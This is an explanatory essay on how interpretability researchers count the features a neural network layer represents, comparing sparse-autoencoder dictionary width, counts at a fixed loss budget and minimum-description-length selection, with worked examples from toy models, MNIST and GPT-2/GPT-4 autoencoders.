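# Counting a neural network's features at a fixed loss budget or by shortest description

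## Features, dimensions and why dictionary width is not a count

Features per dimension is the number of features a neural network layer represents divided by the number of coordinates in its activation vector. It measures how heavily features share the layer's dimensions. A value above one means superposition, in which the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Interpretability researchers, who study what the numbers inside a network represent, would like to use the ratio to compare layers and models. But they estimate the number of features with a tool whose size they choose themselves, and a larger tool finds more features. Two proposals aim to remove this dependence. One counts features at a fixed level of error, and the other counts them at the tool size that gives the shortest description of the network's activations.

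### Activations, features and superposition

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activation vector. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one such vector per token. The length of this vector is the activation dimension, written d here. The architecture fixes d, which is often in the thousands for current models.

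A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that the text is in Arabic script or that the current token belongs to a DNA sequence. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the d-dimensional space of activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation vector as a weighted sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ measures how strongly the feature is present. They found it harder to say what makes a property a feature. Their preferred working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, meaning a single coordinate of its own. They concede that this is slightly circular, and its vagueness makes any count of features vague too.

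A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. A network in superposition uses these extra directions to represent more than d features. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, a readout along one also picks up a little of every active feature that overlaps with it. This interference is rare if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. A nonlinearity such as the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can then remove much of the remaining interference.

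The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest example, which has two features in one dimension. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. The network stores the first as +1 and the second as −1 on the same coordinate. A ReLU decoder reads a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second, so it fails only when both are present and cancel, which happens with probability p². The decoder therefore explains a fraction 1 − p/(1−p) of each feature's variance, or about 95 per cent when p is 0.05. The best linear decoder explains half the variance, however rare the features are.

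Even when the features are known, the number counted in that one coordinate depends on the decoder and the error tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 per cent unexplained variance, the count is two for a ReLU decoder and zero if only linear decoders are allowed. Shi and colleagues build this dependence into a measure they call the packing degree, which is the number of listed features that a stated class of decoder can recover to a stated tolerance, divided by the layer's width.

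### A case where counting works

Once someone has stated those conditions, counting is easy in a network whose features are known because the experimenters invented them. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues takes in a list x of n numbers, each of them a feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a hidden vector of d numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

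h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training adjusts the matrix W and the offsets b to reduce the squared difference between x and x′. Column i of W is the direction that the network has assigned to feature i. If the network represents the feature, the squared length of that column comes out close to 1, and if the network ignores the feature it comes out close to 0. Adding up the squared lengths therefore gives roughly the number of features represented. That sum is the squared Frobenius norm of W, the total of the squares of all its entries, so

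features per dimension ≈ ‖W‖²_F / d.

In the main experiment n was 400 and d was 30. All features were equally important and equally sparse, and the experimenters varied only the sparsity. They plotted dimensions per feature, the inverse of the ratio above. As sparsity rises, sharing dimensions adds less to the loss and the curve falls, but it levels off at 1 and at 1/2. At 1, the network holds the equivalent of about 30 features in its 30 dimensions and has no superposition. At 1/2, where the curve stays over a wide range of sparsity, the network holds about 60, because the features form antipodal pairs in which each direction is the exact negative of its partner, as in the +1 and −1 example. At higher sparsity the network packs in still more. When the measure is computed for each feature separately, the values also cluster at other fractions, including 2/3 of a dimension for features arranged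 in triangles and 2/5 for pentagons.

This count behaves like a property of the network. Increasing the number of candidate features, n, made little difference as long as n was much larger than the number of hidden dimensions, d, and doubling d doubled the number of features learned.

The Frobenius count is still only approximate. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, rebuilt the toy model and tested it with 160 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature absent 99 per cent of the time. The average squared column length was about 1.40, not 1. The Frobenius count would then be about 224 features, or 11.2 per dimension, although only 160 exist and the true ratio cannot exceed 8. Elhage and colleagues had seen a possible cause in their pentagon arrangements, where the network uses a negative offset to cut off small interference and lengthens its directions to compensate.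 Bal also found that insufficient training can look like superposition. With 20 features in 20 dimensions and the same sparsity, about 82 per cent of the features seemed to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000.

Errors of this kind are easy to catch when the experimenter can inspect each column of W. The weights of a trained language model don't list its features in this way. Shi and colleagues point out that a researcher must first assume that features correspond to directions and then estimate those directions from data.

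### Sparse autoencoders and their scores

The commonest estimator is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list f(x) of D non-negative numbers, most of them zero. The decoder turns the list back into an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

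f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The D columns of W_dec form a dictionary of directions, and D is the dictionary width. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for Google's public collection of SAEs, uses this term to distinguish the learned direction from the feature that the network is thought to have. A latent may or may not correspond to a feature, so D, the number of latents, is not a count of features.

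With more directions than dimensions there are endlessly many ways to rebuild the same vector. Training settles on one that uses few latents by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The penalty can be the sum of the entries of f(x), as in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), or the number of non-zero entries, as in Gemma Scope 2. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. In each case the researcher sets both D and the strength of the pressure towards sparsity.

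The average number of non-zero latents per input is the dictionary's L0. It trades off against distortion, the error left after reconstruction, which has two main measures. The first, the fraction of variance explained, compares the squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than that guess. The second is the increase in the language model's loss, the penalty for poor predictions of the next token, when x̂ replaces x. Bricken and colleagues report this as the share of loss recovered. For their dictionary of 4,096 latents, the substitution added 21 per cent of the loss that deleting the layer's output would have added, so the dictionary recovered 79 per cent. Their largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5 per cent.

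An error budget has to specify which error it limits, because SAEs with similar variance explained can differ in downstream loss. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models at target L0 values of 80 and 160. The higher value had only a limited effect on variance explained but generally improved the downstream loss. McDougall and colleagues found that, at roughly the same level of unexplained variance, SAEs on the residual stream (the running total that passes from layer to layer) damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs on the outputs of individual components.

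### One latent or three

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of many widths, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on the 512-neuron layer of a small one-layer language model. D/d ranged from 1 to 256, but the network was the same each time.

In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller one. The standard example is base64, a scheme for writing arbitrary computer data in ordinary letters, digits and a couple of symbols. The dictionary of 512 latents had a single latent for base64, which appeared to respond to every token in such strings. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, which together responded to about the same tokens. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it most and found text in ASCII, the basic character set for English. The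 dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents.

The finer latents capture real distinctions. The letter latent and the digit latent predict largely the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to another digit. Two digits in a row would normally have formed a single token, so a token made of one digit is evidence against a digit coming next. The broad latent is equally real, since all these strings are base64. One dictionary gives one feature and the next gives three, and both descriptions are accurate at their own level of detail. In one of the larger dictionaries, the same process produced over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Some latents also merge as the dictionary grows, so the splits do not form a neat tree.

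Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries summarise it. If they are right, a correct count exists in the limit, although no one has reached it. The conjecture is disputed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue against any privileged width in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. But Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) find many latents that persist at every larger dictionary size in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*.

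Removing latents that are rarely or never active does not turn dictionary width into a count of features. Of the 4,096 latents above, 168 were never active on 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million. Without both groups, 3,636 remain and the ratio falls from 8 per dimension to 7.1, but a wider dictionary would still give a larger figure. For selected layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues publish dictionaries of about 16,000 latents and of about a million. Calculating features per dimension from the width could give values that differ by a factor of about sixty for the same layer.

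D/d is thus a setting the researcher chooses, like the magnification of a microscope. Turning it into a count requires a rule for choosing D. The researcher could set a loss budget ε, the largest distortion allowed, and take the count from the smallest dictionary that stays within it. Another option is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. Both rules draw on information theory.

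### Bits, codes and distortion

A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes/no question. An efficient code gives short codewords to common messages and long ones to rare messages: a message of probability p gets about −log₂ p bits. The average length under such a code is the entropy. For a yes/no variable that comes out "yes" with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

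Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of a sequence of 10,000 binary digits with about four times as many 0s as 1s. The proportion of 1s, p, is 0.2 and the entropy H(p) is 0.72 bits per digit, so a good code needs roughly 7,200 bits, compared with 10,000 for a record of fair coin tosses. A latent's state on a given input is also binary, either active or inactive. Since most latents are rarely active, encoding the state of one takes far less than a bit on average.

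The receiver of a message also has to know the code. In a two-part code the sender transmits the codebook first and then the messages written with it, and the total cost is

L(codebook) + L(messages, given the codebook).

Grünwald illustrates the balance with curve fitting. A polynomial with many coefficients takes many bits to state but leaves only small deviations to record, while a straight line takes few bits but leaves large deviations. The shortest total usually falls between these extremes. For activations, the codebook is the dictionary, which contains D × d numbers, or about 2.1 million for 4,096 latents on a 512-neuron layer. The messages record which latents are active in each activation vector and how strongly, along with any correction still needed. A wider dictionary lengthens the first part and, if the new latents are useful, shortens the second. The sender must also decide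 how precisely to state the numbers in the codebook, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that this choice also shifts the balance between the two parts. Grünwald warns that the same codebook can be long under one code and short under another, so the result risks being arbitrary unless some principle fixes the code.

A layer's width limits how many different messages it can hold only at a stated precision. Activations are real numbers, and sending one exactly could take infinitely many bits, so the sender has to accept some error. The rate is the number of bits spent per activation vector, and the distortion is the error that remains. Lower distortion requires a higher rate. Shi and colleagues give a bound for a layer with d coordinates, each between −R and R, when the receiver can distinguish values δ apart. Such a layer can carry at most d · log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits. With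 R = 1 and δ = 0.1, each coordinate has 21 distinguishable values and can carry about 4.4 bits. Reducing δ to 0.01 raises this to about 7.7 bits, and the bound grows without limit as δ approaches zero.

The base64 latents fit the same scheme. A dictionary with three latents for the category needs a larger codebook than a dictionary with one, but it leaves less error on individual tokens. Choosing between them requires either a limit on the error or a rate for converting error into bits.

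## The view that the shortest description fixes the count

A limit on error cannot fix the number of features by itself. In a layer with d dimensions, any d independent directions can rebuild every activation vector exactly if all of them may be active at once, with weights of either sign. The smallest dictionary within the limit therefore never needs more than d directions, whatever the network represents. Minimising the number of active latents instead lets the dictionary grow until each input has its own latent. Researchers who favour description length point out that active latents and a larger dictionary both add bits to the description. They would count the features in the dictionary that gives the shortest total description.

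### The simplest factorization

In May 2023, interpretability researchers at the AI company Anthropic had no satisfactory definition of a feature, and their search methods required them to choose the number of features in advance. In a note in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, they proposed defining features as the simplest factorization of the activations and wondered whether this could solve both problems.

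A factorization splits a table of activations A, with one row per input, into two tables, A = SV. Each row of V is a direction in the dictionary. S is the sparse code, which records the directions each input uses and how strongly. To measure simplicity, the researchers sorted the entries of each table into a histogram with 100 bins. An entry from a bin that holds a share q of its table's entries takes −log₂ q bits, and the sum over both tables is the total information. If 97 per cent of the entries in S are zero, each zero takes about 0.04 bits, while a value from a bin that holds one entry in a thousand takes about 10. V is the codebook here and S holds the messages, so a larger dictionary can raise or lower the total.

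They tried this on synthetic data, generating sparse vectors with a chosen number of underlying factors. They projected the vectors at random into 32 dimensions and ran an older form of dictionary learning with a range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties. When they plotted squared error against total information, the solutions "bounced" at the dictionary size that matched the true number of factors. Solutions of that size had the best combinations of low error and low information. These solutions also scored best on a measure of agreement with the true directions that Sharkey and colleagues had devised.

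The bounce is the best evidence that description length can be used to count features, not only to rank dictionaries. But it comes from data that consisted of a fixed number of sparse directions, and real activations may not have that structure. Anthropic's researchers asked readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting, and said that similar bounces in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find.

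The use of code length to size a dictionary is older than this work on language models. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, applied it to patches of greyscale photographs, each 8 by 8 pixels. If a dictionary rebuilds a patch with coefficients a and leaves an error e, their total is

L(e, given a and the dictionary) + L(a, given the dictionary) + L(dictionary).

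The message for each patch encodes how many directions are active, which ones, and the sign and size of each coefficient. It also includes the error to the nearest grey level, so that the receiver can recover the patch exactly. The dictionary adds to the description length too. With n training patches, Ramírez and Sapiro encode each of the 64 numbers in a direction to a precision of 1/√n. This takes roughly ½ log₂ n bits per number, or about 10 bits for a million patches.

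One version of the algorithm adds directions one at a time and stops when the total message length no longer falls. Another begins with a large dictionary and removes the least used directions as long as that shortens the message. Starting from 256 directions, the second version kept 250 for a general collection of photographs. This dictionary encoded new photographs from the same collection at an average of 4.1 bits per pixel, compared with 8 in the original files.

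Total information worked less well on a language model. Bricken and colleagues, who included everyone who wrote the May note, hoped to use it to choose among SAEs for their one-layer model, but found that it did not generally track sparsity or how interpretable the latents seemed. An SAE with hundreds of active latents per input and a low error could have less total information than a sparser one with a higher error. Such SAEs differ in accuracy as well as efficiency, so their ranking depends on how many bits a given amount of error is worth. If every candidate has the same error, the ranking does not depend on that conversion.

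### The definition at a fixed error

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, set the error first. They treat an SAE as a means of sending activations to a friend who accepts a tolerance ε, measured either as squared error or as a change in the language model's own loss. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each activation vector, the values of the latents. The description length, DL, is the total number of bits. The minimal description length at tolerance ε is

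MDL_ε(x) = min DL(SAE), taken over SAEs with Loss(x, x̂) < ε.

An SAE that reaches this minimum is ε-MDL-optimal. A researcher would get features per dimension by counting the latents that are ever active and dividing by d. The answer still depends on ε, but once ε is fixed, the researcher no longer chooses the width.

Ayonrinde and colleagues claim less for the result than the May note did. They say they cannot guarantee that an SAE's latents are the true generating factors of a system. They argue that latents make up explanations, and that the shorter of two equally accurate explanations is better. The note proposed defining a feature by the shortest factorization, so the count from that factorization would be the true count by definition.

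Short messages are not always intelligible. An elaborate nonlinear decoder might rebuild the activations from fewer bits than any SAE needs, but nobody could interpret one number in its code without knowing the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call independent additivity. If z is the list of latent activations and e(z) is the explanation it provides, then

e(z) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

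This requirement means that understanding each latent separately is enough to understand them together. An ordinary SAE decoder meets it because it adds one vector to the output for each active latent. Without it, someone studying a dictionary of 25,000 latents might have to consider interactions in about 312 million pairs, as well as in larger groups.

Independent additivity also determines how to count the bits. If people can interpret the latents separately, the code should describe them separately, and the description length is then the sum of the latents' individual entropies. Ayonrinde and colleagues select an SAE in five steps:

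1. Choose the tolerance ε.
2. Train a set of SAEs, with different widths and levels of sparsity, that stay within it.
3. Round the latent activations more and more coarsely until the error would exceed the tolerance. This gives the precision the code needs.
4. Compute the entropy of each latent's rounded activations and add up the results: H = −Σ pᵢ(v) log₂ pᵢ(v), where pᵢ(v) is the share of inputs on which latent i takes the rounded value v.
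5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

The fourth step omits the bits needed to send the decoder, which is the codebook in this two-part code. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave them out because the sender transmits the decoder only once, so the number of bits per input shrinks as the dataset grows. The amount of data can therefore affect the result, as can the rounding in the third step.

The procedure also takes a lot of compute, since researchers have to train a whole family of SAEs to keep one. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that later work could include the entropy in the training objective.

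### What an active latent costs

For quick comparisons they use an upper bound that doesn't require the distribution of each latent. If L0 latents out of D are active on an input, and each active value takes B bits, then

DL ≲ L0 (B + log₂ D).

The term log₂ D is the number of bits needed to identify one latent out of D. Doubling the dictionary size adds one bit for every active latent, so a wider dictionary gives a shorter description only if it lowers L0 enough to compensate.

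The worked example is an SAE that Bloom released for layer 8 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in a version with 768 coordinates per layer. It has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on an average token. With 7 bits per value, each active latent takes 7 + 14.6 = 21.6 bits, so a token takes about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 coordinates themselves at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. By the same bound, a dictionary with 50,000 latents would have to reach the same error with no more than about 62 active latents per token to avoid a longer description.

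A dictionary at the other extreme has a separate latent for every vector the layer could produce, so exactly one is active each time. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the SAE's training sequences were 128 tokens long, so D is 50,257¹²⁸ and naming one latent takes about 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues report a total of 13,993 bits for this code, which is 1,999 multiplied by 7. Their formula adds the 7 instead, which gives about 2,006. With the corrected total, the SAE still has the shortest description of the three, but the dense vector now has the longest, rather than the one-latent-per-vector code.

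As Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is slightly unfair, because the SAE is lossy and they treat the other two codes as lossless. The SAE explains 93 per cent of the variance. If the dense code could also lose 7 per cent of it, it would need far fewer than 5,376 bits. By a standard result in information theory, an ideal code that encodes many vectors together would need at most ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1.9 bits per coordinate, which is about 1,470 bits for the whole vector. It would need even fewer if most of the variance lay in a few directions.

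The bound also overstates the SAE's description length, because it includes the order of the 65 active latents. Specifying only which 65 are active takes about 650 bits instead of 950, which lowers the SAE's total to about 1,100. These adjustments leave it unclear which code would be shorter at equal error. The example includes only one SAE, so it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show which width is best.

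Leaving the decoder out of the description length matters most for the dictionary that memorises. No real dataset contains anything like 50,257¹²⁸ different vectors, so a more realistic case is a billion tokens with one latent for each. Naming a latent then takes only about 30 bits, and by the bound a token takes about 37, far less than with the SAE. But the sender also has to transmit 768 numbers for every latent, which takes 5,376 bits, and each latent serves a single token, so the dictionary saves nothing over sending the vectors directly. The decoder of the 25,000-latent SAE takes about 134 million bits at the same precision, or 0.13 bits per token over the billion. The decoder's bits can therefore be left out when the width stays fixed as the data grow, but they have to be counted when the dictionary grows with the data.

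### Choosing a width for handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues made a fairer comparison on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The SAEs learned to rebuild the images themselves rather than a network's activations. The researchers compared SAEs with different widths and numbers of active latents that reached the same squared error, 0.0150, on test images. They rounded each active value to about 5 bits, which changed the error by about 0.0001 on average, roughly as much as it already varied between SAEs.

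Narrow SAEs needed many active latents to reach the target. Their description length grew in proportion to L0, which suggests that most of the bits encoded the active latents' values. The latents looked like small sections of digits or, in the densest SAEs, like the diffuse patterns that principal component analysis produces. Wide SAEs had few active latents but needed more bits to identify them, and their latents resembled whole digits from the dataset. An SAE of intermediate width gave the shortest description. Its latents looked like longer line segments and pen strokes, many of which could form part of several digits.

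All these SAEs had the same error, so an error limit alone could not have settled the choice between strokes and whole digits. Minimising L0 would have favoured whole digits. Description length was shortest at an intermediate width, where the latents also make the most sense as parts of a digit. Outside synthetic data, this agreement between compression and interpretability is the main support for the view.

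The support is limited, however. Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the latents by eye, on one small dataset, at one tolerance. They compare the minimum to the bounce in Anthropic's experiment, but nobody knows how many strokes the digits "really" contain, so the minimum can't be checked against a true count. They also noticed that description length began to rise at about the width where the number of dead latents started to grow, though they did not test this systematically. If the pattern held elsewhere, researchers could use dead latents to detect, with little computation, that a dictionary had passed its best width.

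### When two features take three latents

The same reasoning gives a rule for feature splitting. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept a split that introduces a new distinction and regard any other split as a waste of dictionary space. Their example of waste, taken from Bricken and colleagues, is a dictionary with dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts.

They work through a small case with two yes/no features, A and B, whose directions are v_A and v_B. The layer can produce four vectors: zero, v_A, v_B and v_A + v_B. A dictionary with one latent for each feature can rebuild all four. So can a dictionary with three latents, where one stands for A without B, one for B without A, and one, with direction v_A + v_B, for both together. At most one of these three is active at a time.

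The reconstruction error is the same in both cases. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the features and p_AB the probability that both are present. With H(p) as the entropy of a yes/no variable, the costs per input are

two latents: H(p_A) + H(p_B)

three latents: H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB).

If each feature is present on 10 per cent of inputs, the results are as follows.

| Probability that both are present | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
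|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

When the features are independent, they occur together so rarely that a separate latent for the combination slightly lengthens the description. When they occur together on 8 per cent of inputs, the third latent saves about a quarter of a bit per input. The two dictionaries give equally long descriptions when the features occur together on about 2.5 per cent of inputs, two and a half times the rate expected by chance. These figures leave out the bits needed to state the third direction. In a layer with 768 coordinates, at 7 bits each, the saving in the second case would offset those bits after about 21,000 inputs.

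L0 is lower with three latents in both rows, as it is whenever the features ever occur together. On inputs with both features, the smaller dictionary has two active latents and the larger has one. The counts are equal on all other inputs, so L0 falls by exactly p_AB. A measure that counts only active latents leaves out the extra dictionary entry and the longer list of latents that the sender has to choose from.

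This argument extends beyond three latents. The same thing happens in the many SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of the activations instead of their number. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains that if two latents with different directions are active on one datapoint, a single latent aligned with that datapoint can fit it equally well at a lower penalty. It concludes that, with enough width, one of the best possible solutions has a separate latent for every datapoint. Fewer are enough if many datapoints lie in the same direction. For data arranged in a two-dimensional cross, the best solution for a dictionary of 30 latents used only four, one for each arm.

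Description length can limit splitting, but it does not always return the number of directions that produced the data. In the second row of the table, the layer's vectors come from two directions, but the shortest description uses three latents. Someone who thinks the layer has two features will regard this as a miscount. On the May note's definition, a combination common enough to shorten the description is itself a feature. The count changed from two to three although v_A and v_B stayed the same. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) likewise finds that the best dictionary depends on which concepts occur together in the data.

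The choice between two and three latents also depends largely on independent additivity, which requires the code to describe each latent separately. If the code could describe all the latents jointly, the second case would take about 0.680 bits with either dictionary, because both distinguish the same four possibilities with the same probabilities. Description length would then differ only by the bits needed to state the third direction. Ayonrinde and colleagues also allow tree-structured codes, which can shorten the description further by sending a narrow latent only when a broader one is active.

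### How sharply the minimum picks a width

A minimum is useful for counting only if dictionaries of other sizes give noticeably longer descriptions. Width enters the bound through a logarithm, so its direct effect on the total is weak. Ramírez and Sapiro got similar description lengths from dictionaries of very different sizes, all learned for a single photograph of boats. Their backward method, which prunes a large dictionary, ended with 170 directions and 5.13 bits per pixel. Their forward method, which adds directions one at a time, stopped at 34 directions and 5.19 bits. A faster version of the forward method stopped at 20 directions and 5.22 bits.

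The largest of these dictionaries is more than eight times the size of the smallest, but its code is less than 2 per cent shorter. Each patch has 64 pixels, so the three results correspond to about 2.7, 0.5 and 0.3 directions per dimension. In a neural network, only the first figure would suggest superposition. The three methods search in different ways and may not have found the best dictionary of each size, so the true curve could be somewhat steeper. Still, a small failure of the search was enough to move the number of directions per dimension from one side of 1 to the other.

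Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, ran into a similar difficulty with a more complete code. They studied the image model DINOv3 and set the tolerance by rounding its activations more and more coarsely until performance suffered. Image classification and segmentation were essentially unaffected when the rounded activations retained 80 per cent of the variance. Depth estimation needed about 90 per cent of the variance to keep 95 per cent of its accuracy.

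Fel and colleagues' total description length covers the identities of the active units, the units' values, the remaining error, and the dictionary, whose length they spread over all the tokens. It therefore includes the decoder term that Ayonrinde and colleagues drop. Fel and colleagues used the total mainly to decide how many directions to group into a single unit. Because the minima were shallow and the grid of settings was coarse, they trusted the direction of the effect but not any single best value. A feature count taken from a shallow minimum needs a range as well as a best value. For the photograph of boats, a range that allowed descriptions up to 2 per cent longer than the best would include both 20 directions and 170.

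## The view that the count is relative to a loss budget

A shallow minimum is a problem only if researchers expect one width to be right. They can instead treat the count as a function of the error they allow, so that a layer has a number of features per dimension at each stated level of error rather than a single number overall. Similarly, the number of islands off a coast depends on the smallest rock the mapmaker draws, but mapmakers who agree on that size can still compare two coasts. The packing degree of Shi and colleagues is already a function of the allowed error, for features that someone has listed. A budgeted count extends the idea to trained networks, where nobody has such a list.

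### The smallest dictionary within the budget

For a loss budget ε and an upper limit k on L0, the budgeted count is

N(ε, k) = the smallest D for which some dictionary of D latents has L0 ≤ k and distortion ≤ ε,

and features per dimension is N(ε, k)/d. Distortion and L0 are both averages over inputs, so the researcher has to name the inputs too.

Both this rule and the ε-MDL rule start from a tolerance, but the ε-MDL rule then minimizes the number of bits, while this one minimizes the number of latents. The budgeted count therefore needs no code and no decision about precision, but the researcher has to choose k. The count also leaves out the extra information that a wider dictionary conveys through which latents are active.

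Loosening either limit can only lower the count or leave it unchanged. The choice of budget doesn't affect how two layers rank if one has a lower count than the other at every ε and k, but it does if their curves cross.

Nobody can search every possible dictionary, so in practice the count comes from trained SAEs. If an SAE with D latents meets the budget, N(ε, k) is at most D. Missing the budget is much weaker evidence that N(ε, k) is greater than D, because better training might have succeeded. Claims about superposition require N(ε, k) to be greater than d, so they rely on narrow dictionaries missing the budget, and this evidence is only as good as the effort that went into training those dictionaries.

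### Why the number of active latents has to be stated

The case for description length began from the fact that, with no limit on L0, d signed latents rebuild every activation exactly. The latents of an ordinary SAE cannot be negative, but any number is the difference of two non-negative ones:

xᵢ = max(xᵢ, 0) − max(−xᵢ, 0).

With non-negative latents, two per coordinate, one for each sign, are enough to reconstruct every activation exactly. This dictionary has 2d latents and meets every loss budget. Features per dimension can therefore never exceed 2 with non-negative latents, or 1 with signed ones, whatever the network represents. The 2 reflects only the treatment of signs. If the activations are bounded, the SAE can use its decoder offset to make every coordinate non-negative, and then d latents are enough. So a loss budget without a limit on L0 can never show superposition.

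Real SAEs start to behave this way well before every latent is active. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a layer of GPT-2 small, where d is 768. At 512 active latents per token, many of the learned latents were active much of the time, and the SAEs' error depended much less on width.

At the other extreme, k is 1. Each input then gets a single latent, and the dictionary has to place a direction near every activation vector. Suppose the vectors have length 1 and fill an r-dimensional region. Cells of radius ρ cover such a region if there are about C/ρʳ of them, where C depends on the region's size. The squared error within a cell is proportional to ρ², so

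N(ε, 1) ≈ C′ · ε^(−r/2).

With r = 3, halving ε multiplies the count by 2^(3/2), or about 2.8, and reducing ε to a tenth multiplies it by about 32. With r = 20, halving ε multiplies it by 1,024. The count measures the size of the region and the fineness of the grid. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent can reconstruct everything perfectly without revealing any structure.

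A circle in two dimensions shows both effects. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from such a circle and found that covering it with more latents, each active on a shorter arc, slightly lowered the training loss. The budgeted count for the same circle depends on how many latents may be active at once and how much error is allowed. If two may be active, three directions 120 degrees apart reconstruct every point exactly, which gives 1.5 latents per dimension. If only one may be active, N evenly spaced directions leave an average squared error of about (π/N)²/3. Reducing that error to 1 per cent takes 19 latents, or 9.5 per dimension, and reducing it to half a per cent takes 26, or 13 per dimension.

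Intermediate values of k change how fast the count grows as well as its level. If r + 1 latents may be active, the dictionary's directions can lie at the corners of small flat tiles, and mixing a tile's corners gives the points inside it. The distance between a smooth curved surface and a flat tile shrinks with the square of the tile's size, so the squared error shrinks with the fourth power, and the count grows only as ε^(−r/4). With r = 3 and four active latents, halving ε multiplies the count by about 1.7 instead of 2.8.

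A strict limit on L0 can make data with no features seem to be in superposition. For example, if the data is random Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions and 32 latents may be active at once, a dictionary of 768 perpendicular directions captures only about a quarter of the variance, and no dictionary of 768 directions can capture half. A budget of 50 per cent unexplained variance therefore requires more than one latent per dimension, even for pure noise. This means the ratio of latents to dimensions at a single point (ε, k) cannot distinguish structured data from noise. How the count changes with ε is more informative.

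### How the count grows as the budget tightens

Gao and colleagues measured this growth on GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. Their SAEs keep only the k largest latents on each token, which sets L0 directly. The error, as a share of the variance, followed

error ≈ A(k) · D^(−α(k)) + B(k).

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, while the second doesn't depend on width. At k = 32, the fitted values are about 1.49 for A, 0.163 for α and 0.20 for B. Both α and B depend on k, the number of active latents. As k increases, extra width helps more and B falls.

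Solving the formula for D turns it into a budgeted count:

N(ε, k) ≈ [A(k) / (ε − B(k))]^(1/α(k)).

The published coefficients imply roughly these counts for the one layer of GPT-4:

| Error allowed | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.3 million | 270,000 | 89,000 |
| 0.30 | 16 million | 1.9 million | 410,000 |
| 0.25 | 1 billion | 40 million | 4.4 million |

The largest dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million latents, so the two entries larger than that are extrapolations. At L0 = 32, tightening the budget from 0.35 to 0.30 multiplies the count by about 12. Doubling L0 at a budget of 0.30 divides the count by about 8. *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 thinks in human-understandable concepts*, in The Decoder, reported OpenAI's estimate that a complete set would require billions or even trillions of features. On the budgeted view, such a figure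 means little without a specified error and L0.

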